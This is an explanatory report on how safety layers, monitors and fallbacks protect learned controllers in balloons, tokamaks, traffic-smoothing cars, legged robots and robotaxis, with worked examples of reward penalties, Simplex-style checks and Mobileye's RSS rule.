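A balloon that drifts out of range interrupts phone service but is not harmed. The critical failures are running out of power, flying too low, and letting the pressure inside the balloon get too high or too low, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator for researchers. Greaves and Castro (2022) introduced it in a paper of the same name.

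Candido reports that Loon wrapped its network in a "safety assurance layer" so that the network would always steer safely, but he doesn't describe the layer's rules. The simulator also has a safety layer, which gives some idea of what those rules may have been. When the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity, the simulator's layer stops the pump that makes the balloon sink, and it allows pumping again once the battery is above 5%. The gap prevents rapid switching. The balloon can still rise while the pump is off, because releasing air takes almost no energy.

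According to the documentation, the layer protects the balloon only partially, as the battery rule shows. Suppose the radio equipment drains 1% of the battery an hour and the charge reaches 2.5% six hours before sunrise. Stopping the pump then won't save the balloon, because the radios will use up the remaining charge in two and a half hours. To guarantee power until morning, the layer would have to stop the pump at 6%, or at a higher charge if sunrise were further away. In the terms used for the water tank, 2.5% may lie inside the constraint set but outside the safe set.

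Besides the safety layer, Loon had flight engineers supervising the fleet around the clock, and the balloons carried systems for ending a flight and bringing them down. Neither balloon needed human intervention during the Peru test. Candido's account doesn't give the number of times the safety layer overruled the policy, and a similar count is missing for the X-62A's safety trips.

Pasetsky and colleagues' controller contains both a penalty and a limit for low battery charge, which makes the difference easy to see. It chooses the route with the lowest total cost, and the cost at each step is

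x² + y² + 2,500p

where x and y are the distances from the target in kilometres, and p rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the battery drops past 10%. A balloon 60 km away with a full battery costs 3,600. A balloon 30 km away with an almost flat battery costs 900 + 2,500 = 3,400. The controller would therefore run the battery down to get closer. The cut-off at 2.5% applies however much closer the balloon could get. This controller plans during the flight instead of learning beforehand, but a penalty in a reinforcement-learning reward involves the same kind of trade.

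### Nineteen coils in the TCV tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. If control fails, the plasma may disrupt, a sudden collapse that can damage the walls around it. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and the centre that runs TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, trained networks to control the machine's magnets.

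The network runs 10,000 times a second. Each time, it takes readings from 34 magnetic flux loops, 38 magnetic probes and 19 coils, along with the targets for that moment, and sets the coils' voltages. Conventional control splits this work among several controllers, which engineers have to redesign whenever physicists want a new plasma shape.

No operator could step in quickly enough to correct the plasma, though an operator in a server hall might have several minutes. The most unstable plasma that Degrave and colleagues report had a vertical instability with a growth rate of 1.4 kHz. If an error grows as e^(1,400t), with t in seconds, an error of 1 cm reaches 26 cm, half the width of the vessel, in 2.3 milliseconds. The network can issue 23 commands in that time.

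Degrave and colleagues trained each policy for one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of a physics simulator. They varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and distribution of current from run to run, and included the delays and noise of the real sensors. They then ran the policy on TCV without further training.

In the first demonstration, the policy took control 0.087 seconds into the experiment. Up to the one-second mark, its typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, compared with error goals of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes. Other policies produced more difficult shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

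### How training kept the policy away from limits

The simulator stopped a run as soon as the policy reached a forbidden condition, such as too much current in a coil, and gave the policy a large negative reward. Degrave and colleagues used the same method to keep policies out of conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. They also used it for a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can stick at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. After they marked currents near zero as undesirable, the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

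Degrave and colleagues write that the terminations "enforce operational limits", but they enforce them only in the simulator. On TCV, all that remained was the behaviour the policy had learned. A policy can also earn more reward on average by accepting some risk. Perfect control for one second earns 100 points. Suppose that one policy always earns 90, while a bolder one earns 95 but has a 1% chance of hitting a limit halfway through, which costs it 100 points. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the bolder policy's average is

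0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × (47.5 − 100) = 93.5

so training would favour it. The penalty would have to exceed about 450 points before the cautious policy came out ahead.

Training also discounted later rewards by 1% per step. If a step is one control cycle, as is usual, a penalty 10 milliseconds ahead counts for 37% of its full value and one 50 milliseconds ahead for less than 1%. Penalties therefore still carry enough weight to cover the vertical instability, which develops within a few milliseconds, but they do much less to discourage commands that cause trouble later.

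### What stood behind the policy on TCV?

A conventional controller created the plasma and held it steady until the learned policy took over. Before each experiment, engineers checked that the policy would finish its calculation within the 50 microseconds available. Neither precaution would have blocked a harmful voltage.

Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For tokamaks that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a protection layer such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. They don't describe TCV's own machine-protection systems or the consequences of a failed experiment, but their recommendation implies that TCV could tolerate the disruptions the controllers might cause. If so, a failure mainly meant losing an experiment with about a second of plasma.

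### A safeguard that got in the way at DIII-D

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a learned policy to prevent disruptions on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. Most disruptions begin with a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. Higher plasma pressure is better for fusion but often makes tearing more likely.

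The policy received five profiles of the plasma, including its temperature, density and pressure, each measured at 33 points. It set only the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. The tokamak's existing control system calculated the coil currents and the power of each beam, much as conventional loops follow a setpoint in a chemical plant.

Seo and colleagues trained the policy on a neural network that predicts the plasma's behaviour 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

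R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, from 0 to 1, and k is a threshold. With β at 2.3 and k at 0.5, an increase in T from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the reward from 2.3 to −0.01. This sharp drop gives the policy a strong reason to stay below the threshold, but the threshold applies to a prediction, and the plasma can still tear if the prediction is wrong.

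Seo and colleagues tested three values of the threshold k. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its main phase. At 0.2, the most cautious setting, it disrupted. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the predicted likelihood of tearing rose and the policy commanded a cut in beam power, but the power was already at its minimum. Engineers had set that minimum separately to keep the plasma from falling back into a state that holds heat less well. They had not included it in the training, so the policy had not learned to allow for it.

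An override can therefore cause the failure that a policy is meant to prevent if the override is there to protect something else. Unlike a Simplex fallback, the minimum beam power did not have to keep the system in a safe set. The policy might have acted earlier if it had been trained with the minimum in place.

Other limits in the control system were meant to make the policy's task harder by keeping the plasma in conditions where disruptive tearing is common. These conditions are planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France.

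Before the policy took effect in that session, all but one of the discharges had disrupted. Afterwards, only two did. A loss of plasma current caused the second, and Seo and colleagues say this loss was not directly related to the policy. These results are encouraging, but they come from one session in which conditions changed between discharges, and the team describes the work as a proof of concept. The session also shows that researchers on DIII-D could lose one discharge after another to disruptions and still carry on with the next.

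Wang, Pau and colleagues described another use of machine learning on TCV in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025). They applied it to the ramp-down, when operators lower the plasma current to end an experiment.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a busy motorway, one driver who brakes too hard can start a wave of braking that travels back for miles. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken the wave and save fuel for itself and the cars behind it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learned controller for this purpose, developed for a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Its developers used recordings of real traffic and gave the controller information about conditions further down the road. They report notable fuel savings even when only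 a small share of the cars use it.

In November 2022, researchers tested learned control in about 100 cars on that road, a trial that *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) cites as earlier work. The policy adjusted the settings of each car's factory cruise control, which kept its own safety functions.

Adaptive cruise control treats the set speed as a maximum and slows down when the car ahead is slower. If traffic is moving at 40 mph and the policy sets the speed to 70, the car should still follow at 40. The policy can therefore set the speed far too high without causing a collision, provided that the factory system works. That system was already in cars on sale to the public, so its safety did not depend on anything the researchers had trained.

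The cruise control offers less protection if the policy sets too low a speed. At a setting of 30 mph in 65 mph traffic, it would slow the car, and drivers behind would have to react. A minimum setting relative to the speed of surrounding traffic would address this. The driver can also brake or accelerate, as with any cruise control, but has to notice the problem first.

Drivers usually change the cruise control's set speed only occasionally, while a policy may change it many times a minute, so years of safe use by drivers are weaker evidence that a policy can use it safely. If 100 cars run the same policy, a flaw in it could also make many of them slow down at the same place and time, and each car's cruise control would respond as it does to ordinary traffic.

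### Where the limits were

| Trial | What the policy commanded | Separate protection | Likely cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon | Rise, sink or stay | Safety layer, flight engineers, flight termination | Lost coverage, or at worst a lost balloon |
| TCV | 19 coil voltages | None described for the experiments | A lost experiment |
| DIII-D | Beam power and plasma shape | Existing control system, with limits not designed to stop disruptions | A lost experiment |
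| I-24 | Cruise-control settings | Factory cruise control and driver | A road collision |

The distinction between penalties that shape behaviour and systems that enforce limits fits the balloons and cars well. On Interstate 24, where a failure could have injured people outside the trial, the policy had the least direct control. The distinction fits the tokamaks less well, because the published accounts describe no separate system that would have prevented a disruption if the policy failed. Penalties provided much of the protection there, which the researchers could accept because a disruption had little consequence for them.

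ITER will be less able to tolerate disruptions than TCV or DIII-D. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. A policy with a 1% chance of disruption per discharge would have an excellent record on TCV or DIII-D, but it would still cause about three disruptions in 300 discharges. A simple interlock that cuts the power may not be enough, since an abrupt shutdown could itself disrupt the plasma. ITER would need a fallback that can take over within milliseconds and bring an unstable plasma down safely.

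## What makes a legged robot with a learned gait safe to work near?

Abruptly shutting down a walking robot can cause an accident, as it can at ITER on a larger scale, because the robot falls if its motors lose power. Simulation and testing have made learned gaits reliable enough to sell, but no maker discussed here has published a proof that its robot will stay upright. Factories that use humanoids keep people safe mainly by putting a barrier between them and the robots.

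### How a robot learns to walk

Engineers used to build a gait as a chain of modules. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019) describes a common version. The first module treats the robot as a point mass on a massless leg and calculates where the foot should land next. The second plans the foot's path, and a PID controller makes the leg follow it. A learned gait can replace the whole chain with one neural network that takes the robot's posture and motion as input and sets a target for every joint.

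Training happens in simulation, where falls cost nothing.

1. The simulator runs many copies of the robot at once. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, researchers ran more than 2,000 copies, 1,000 times faster than real time, according to MIT Technology Review's *A dog robot has learned to run faster with machine learning*.
2. Each copy gets slightly different conditions, such as the friction of the floor, the height of the stairs, the robot's mass or the delay before a motor responds.
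3. The network earns reward for going where it is told and loses reward for falling.
4. Engineers copy the finished network to the real robot, often without further training.

The random variation stops the network from relying on one value. If every simulated floor had a friction coefficient of 0.8, the network could learn to push sideways with a force equal to 70% of the robot's weight, and the robot's feet would slip on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.4. Training on values from 0.3 to 1 favors steps that push sideways less, but it wouldn't prepare the robot for an oily floor with a coefficient of 0.1.

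Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Its control network has fewer than a million parameters and is trained on decades of simulated time in three or four days, according to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that engineers then run the network in a second simulator to find behaviors that work only in the first.

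### Spot's hybrid controller

Boston Dynamics chose a less direct design for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. Spot's older controller used model-predictive control, the method Google tried on its server floor. In less than a millisecond, it predicted the results of dozens of different step patterns, scored them and carried out the best one. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with this controller. But the calculations used a lot of computing power, and a change to the scoring that fixed one kind of fall could make Spot perform worse in other situations.

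*Reinforcement Learning with Spot* (Boston Dynamics, 2024) presents release 4.0, in which a learned policy took over the part of the walking strategy that was hardest to program. The model-based controller still does the rest, but no longer has to run many copies of itself. That controller is not a Simplex monitor, and Boston Dynamics does not describe any check that would reject a bad decision by the policy.

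Researchers can also buy a licence to control Spot's joints directly. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a policy that does this, and the RAI Institute reports that Spot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second with it, over three times the top speed of the standard controller. At three times the speed, a robot hits with nine times the energy, so the safety record of the standard gait doesn't apply to the faster one.

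ANYmal also ships with a learned gait, called Trekker. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* describes the same sequence that Boston Dynamics follows: training in simulation, tests on a physical robot, then an update to the whole fleet. NVIDIA, which supplies Digit's simulator, reports that Agility has deployed its learned controller in warehouses and factories. It is less clear how much of the gait that ships on robots from the Chinese company Unitree is learned.

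### How often does it fall?

Boston Dynamics first tested Spot's new policy in simulations of increasing difficulty, for example by lowering friction to find the slipperiest floor Spot could cross reliably. Engineers checked that the policy did better in the scenarios they wanted to improve and no worse in hundreds of others. They then loaded it onto a fleet of the company's own robots, which together walk for more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs, on different floors and in simulated weather. When a robot falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and add it to the training or test set.

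Engineers can measure a fall rate with a fleet of that size. If Spot fell once every 300 hours, the fleet would have about seven falls a week, and engineers could tell in about a month if the rate had halved. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot is now less likely to fall, in its own fleet and at customers' sites, but gives no new figure.

Even a good fall rate offers little protection to someone nearby. At one fall per 300 hours, a person who worked beside the robot 1,800 hours a year would be present for about six falls. Most would probably do no harm, since Spot is low and fairly light, but anyone making a safety case for that person has to assume the robot will fall.

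### Why switching it off is dangerous

When an industrial arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a standing robot has no such safe state. If a humanoid with stiff legs and a centre of mass one metre up is leaning by 2 degrees when it stops correcting its balance, it will be leaning by 30 degrees about 1.1 seconds later. If its knees also go limp, it will drop sooner.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with that controller. Later versions carry a separate onboard safety computer that can step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes as keeping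 the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over.

Spot offers a similar choice. Its software stop turns off the motors if regular messages from an outside computer stop arriving. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. It recommends a setting, named SETTLE_THEN_CUT in Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, in which Spot tries to halt and sit down before the motors turn off.

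To sit down, a robot needs working motors, a correct estimate of its posture and a controller that can balance. A serious fault may take away one of these, and then the robot can only fall. A backup controller for a humanoid would have to take over in mid-stride, from whatever posture the learned gait had left the robot in, whereas Google's backup rules had plenty of time to take over a server hall. Agility doesn't specify which controller stops Digit.

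The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told the Wall Street Journal that when its 80 kg humanoid loses its balance, it first tries to recover and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building (republished in Mint as *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*). That should protect people a few steps away, but not someone right beside it.

A legged robot's forceful balancing movements can also endanger people nearby. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* tells users to power Spot off before lifting it, because it may flail its legs as it tries to balance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* says the company's four-legged robot may cut its motor power when it detects a fall.

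Limiting a robot's speed reduces the harm from collisions but does little about falls. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 80 cm in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, roughly seven times its kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second.

### Barriers, and what might replace them

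Agility reports that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. NVIDIA describes Agility's Digit robots at one warehouse as working "alongside human crews", which is true only loosely. If a barrier can stop a falling robot, the safety of people outside it doesn't depend on the quality of the gait. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with Agility, describes the barriers as about waist high. A robot as tall as a person could topple over one, so its working area has to end well short of the barrier.

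Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes AI algorithms and sensors that detect people nearby so the robot can stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers the response. Suppose sitting down takes two seconds and someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Digit must detect them at least 5 metres away to be seated before they come within 1.8 metres, about the robot's own height. It could not sit down in time if someone stepped out from behind a shelf 2 metres away.

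The detector relies on AI, so Agility also has to show how often it misses a person. The company names measurable performance as one of its principles for using AI in safety, but its account gives no miss rate. In the McKinsey interview, Agility's representative says "we have solved it" about safe work near people. The company's chief technology officer was more cautious in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, calling the robot's computing hardware part of a safety case that Agility is still building. Digit 5 is due to reach its first customers in the first half of 2027, so it has no record in routine service yet.

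Makers of four-legged robots rely more on instructions to users:

- **People:** Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) rules out use in homes or near children. Unitree's instructions, in InDro Robotics' *Safety Instructions*, ask users to keep the robot in view and at least 3 metres from crowds and obstacles.
- **Ground:** Emesent's *Limitations &amp; Safety*, written for customers who mount its mapping equipment on Spot, advises against grass, water, glass and lifts.
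- **Stairs:** iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot* lists steps 7 inches (18 cm) high and 10–11 inches deep.
- **Battery:** Unitree's users should switch the robot off when one bar of charge is left, because it can fall and damage itself when the battery runs low.
- **Stopping distance:** Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes.

These limits protect people only if users follow them. A visitor who walks up to the robot won't have read them.

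### A standard still being written

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was not written for legged robots. The 2025 edition covers safe design, risk reduction and instructions for robots in industrial settings, but not in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, which leaves much to whoever installs it. According to BSI, the British standards body, it doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

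ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Work began in May 2025 with a target of May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still in committee review, with a vote by member countries to follow. Agility, one of the companies that knows most about the problem, is helping to write the standard and has a commercial interest in what it requires.

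The draft does not cover some of the work that legged robots already do. ISO lists nuclear environments and extreme climates among the hazards it excludes, but Boston Dynamics advertises Spot for decommissioning nuclear plants and inspecting frozen Arctic mines. The draft also excludes robots that an operator steers the whole time.

According to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5*, Agility claims that Digit 4 passed an independent assessment against US workplace safety rules on a customer's production line. Since Digit 4 had to work behind barriers, this is probably better evidence for the safety of the whole installation than for the safety of the gait.

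### Injuries so far

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence because it comes from the makers and few of these robots work near people. Agility counts more than 65,000 hours of operation for its Digit robot, but if Digit worked behind barriers during those hours, they are very little evidence of how safe it is to stand next to.

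The known incidents happened in public places. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, a humanoid kicked a child who was too close to it during a martial-arts show. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, the child was not seriously hurt and the organisers stopped the show. In a California restaurant, a robot began to move uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. Neither report establishes whether a learned controller was at fault.

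### Does anyone guarantee the gait?

None of these makers offers a formal guarantee of stability for a learned gait. Agility calls its network an "always on" safety layer and writes that the robot "must never fall", but it supports this only with training and tests. Boston Dynamics claims its policy works better on average across the simulated conditions it was trained on, so the robot could still fall badly in some of them.

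It would be hard to prove that a legged robot will keep its balance. Its equations of motion change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, which makes a safe set even harder to find. The proof would also have to assume a minimum friction and a maximum push, and the site's owner would have to enforce both limits. Such a proof wouldn't have prevented the kick to the child in Xinjiang, because a robot can kick someone without losing its balance.

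It might be more useful to prove only that the robot can sit down safely from a known set of postures and speeds. A Simplex monitor could then stop the learned gait before the robot left that set, so the controlled stop would no longer depend on the gait that had just failed.

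## What stops a robotaxi when its learned driver goes wrong?

A robotaxi has a simpler fallback than a walking robot because it can stop without falling over. It may also have a separate check that rejects a dangerous path before the car follows it, and it can ask remote staff for advice. No company discussed here has published a proof that these safeguards work together. In two of the best-known robotaxi failures, a safeguard caused the problem. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023, and Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets in 2025 while waiting for remote staff to respond.

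### From sensors to brakes

A modular driving system, or stack, divides the work among parts that engineers can test separately:

sensors → perception → prediction → planning → trajectory check → actuation

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 12 m/s (27 mph) and a delivery van has stopped 20 m ahead.

1. **Perception** turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, including the van.
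2. **Prediction** estimates what each object will do next. Here it wrongly predicts that the van is about to pull away.
3. **Planning** produces a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Because of the bad prediction, it keeps the car at 12 m/s.
4. **The trajectory check** ignores the prediction and treats the van as stationary. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s², it needs 12 × 0.2 + 12²/(2 × 5) = 16.8 m to stop. Another half-second at 12 m/s would leave only 14 m, so the check rejects the trajectory and substitutes one that brakes now.
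5. **Actuation** turns the new trajectory into brake pressure, and the car stops 3.2 m behind the van.

This check works like a Simplex monitor. It makes up for the bad prediction, but it would not have helped if perception had missed the van.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard of this kind for an existing driving network. It checks the final command instead of the trajectory, using five hand-written rules on obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. For a red light at distance d, the rule works out the highest speed from which the car can still stop, then turns it into a limit on the command:

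v_stop = √(2ad)

limit = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

Here v is the car's speed, a its braking rate, and v_comfort a scaling constant. The command runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). With d = 10 m, a = 4 m/s² and v_comfort = 5 m/s, the limit for a car travelling at 10 m/s is about −0.21. The guard would replace a light-throttle command from the network with −0.21, but it would not change a command of −0.5, which brakes harder than the limit requires.

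On simulated driving benchmarks, the guard raised the network's success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The remaining collisions show how much a short list of rules can miss. The guard also gets most of its information about the scene from the network it supervises, although one of its channels uses radar to detect any kind of solid object on the planned path.

### Waymo's validation layer

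Waymo's own system is less modular than the diagram. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a driver made of large neural networks. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead on a road with a clear lane. Both feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then verifies these trajectories.

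Waymo trains the networks jointly, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which the validation layer can check. Pure end-to-end policies, which Waymo opposes, may not produce any such descriptions.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer as independent and "AI-based". The layer checks every trajectory the driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. These accounts come from the company's own blog posts, which don't report how many trajectories the layer rejects, how many dangerous ones it misses, or what the car does after a rejection.

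### Can a learned check be a trusted monitor?

A Simplex monitor must be simple enough to verify, but one trained by reinforcement learning may be as hard to verify as the driver it checks.

Waymo's description fits at least two designs. Engineers may have written the limits as fixed rules and used networks only to supply the inputs, such as how slippery the road is. They could then verify the rules, but a wrong input would still produce a wrong result. Alternatively, a network may check whether a trajectory breaks a limit, in which case the limit is hard only if the network detects every violation.

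Waymo has a good reason to use learning in its monitor. A fixed rule against crossing a solid line would trap a car behind a broken-down lorry, and a police officer's hand signals can overrule a red light. Even Patiño Idarraga and colleagues had to relax their obstacle rule when the network was already steering around the obstacle. But once a network makes these judgements, the evidence that the monitor works comes from testing, as it does for the learned driver.

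It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them, so at least some of the check's information seems to come from the model it is checking.

Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 miles, and the check misses 1 in 100 of them. If the misses are independent of the cause, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every 10 million miles. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous trajectories arise because the shared perception has missed an object, and the check misses all of those. One then gets through about every 900,000 miles. Even if the check caught all the others, one would still get through every million miles.

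### Checks with their own perception

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a more clearly separate design in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026). The company says a collision check uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the check runs in parallel with the main system and processes raw sensor data with a mix of deep learning and geometric algorithms.

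A geometric algorithm can brake for a cluster of laser points in the car's path without recognising it as a person, a sofa or a fallen tree. It may therefore catch an object that the main system overlooks because nothing in the training data looked like it. But both systems use sensors on the same vehicle, so dirt on a lens or heavy spray could affect both. Zoox's check is also partly learned, and at least the learned part would need the same scrutiny as Waymo's.

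A company could go further and run a complete rule-based driver in parallel with the learned one. If the learned driver failed, the rule-based one could continue the journey, whereas a collision check may only be able to brake. But engineers would have to write and maintain a second driver good enough for the same streets. NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* promises diversity and redundancy in computers, sensors and software. A full rule-based driver would fit that description, but so would a much simpler backup.

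### Mobileye's following-distance rule

The best-known formal rule in driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to formalise the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. They start from five common-sense rules:

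- Don't hit a car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

To find the shortest safe gap behind another car, they assume that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up until it has had time to respond, then brakes gently:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

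Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s²:

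d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m

Most of that gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. If both braked at 8 m/s², 14.3 m would be enough.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to d, the car has to brake once its response time is over. The formula makes d long enough that the cars can't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, and then the same argument applies. With several cars around, the software calculates the highest permitted acceleration for each one and uses the lowest.

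This makes RSS a natural rule for a Simplex monitor, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use a version of it in their guard. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rule for forward motion, done in a theorem prover, and monitors derived from it that check cars in simulation.

### What the RSS proof assumes

The rule assumes that the front car will not reverse or brake harder than b_max. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car in the example has to brake at about 7 m/s² to avoid it, rather than the 4 m/s² the rule requires. That may be impossible on a wet road. Engineers could assume that any car might stop instantly, but the safe distance would then rise to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the rule's values.

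The proof also assumes that the car knows its distance from the car ahead and both cars' speeds. If perception misses the car ahead, the robotaxi can't apply the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality in a billion hours.

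If each of the two subsystems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of every 32,000, independent errors would coincide about once in a billion hours. But if even 1% of each subsystem's errors are shared because fog or low sun affects both at once, errors would coincide about once in 3 million hours.

Even when all its assumptions hold, RSS promises only that the car won't cause an accident. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Webb, Smith and colleagues raise two objections to rules of this kind in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). First, people would have to agree on values for a wide range of traffic situations. Second, some of the methods focus on avoiding fault, when the car should also respond to other people's mistakes. The fifth RSS rule partly answers the second objection.

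### Where should the car stop?

If a trip can't continue, the car has to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system such as Waymo's has to do this without human help. Webb and colleagues describe three responses, and the choice among them depends on the fault and the surrounding traffic. The last column of this table adds the main danger each one leaves.

| Response | When it is suitable | Remaining danger |
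|---|---|---|
| Drive on to a suitable place, such as a side street | A mild fault, with the main software still in control | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Pull off the road | The car can still see and steer, but should not go far | Someone or something in the way |
| Stop in place | A severe or total failure | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |

These manoeuvres need working equipment, so Waymo specifies duplicate brake and steering actuators. A second computer can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails. After a total failure, lower-level computers simply apply the brakes.

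The definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard for where the car stops. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has been arguing for such a standard for four years. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't and waits there for remote help.

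### Help from remote staff

Robotaxi companies use remote staff in different ways. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a Waymo car sends them a request when it is unsure how to proceed, but they don't take control. Webb and colleagues add that the car handles the driving throughout and doesn't need a constant connection to operate safely.

This kind of advice helps a car that has stopped or is moving slowly, but it comes far too late to prevent a collision one second away, so it is not a fallback in the Simplex sense. It also requires a working phone network and enough people free to answer.

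### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). An engineering review commissioned for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which required the car to clear the lane. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

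The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been the right response. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but only if the car knows what is around and beneath it. A check for obstacles on the way to the kerb might have found nothing, since the woman was under the car. An RSS distance would not have helped either.

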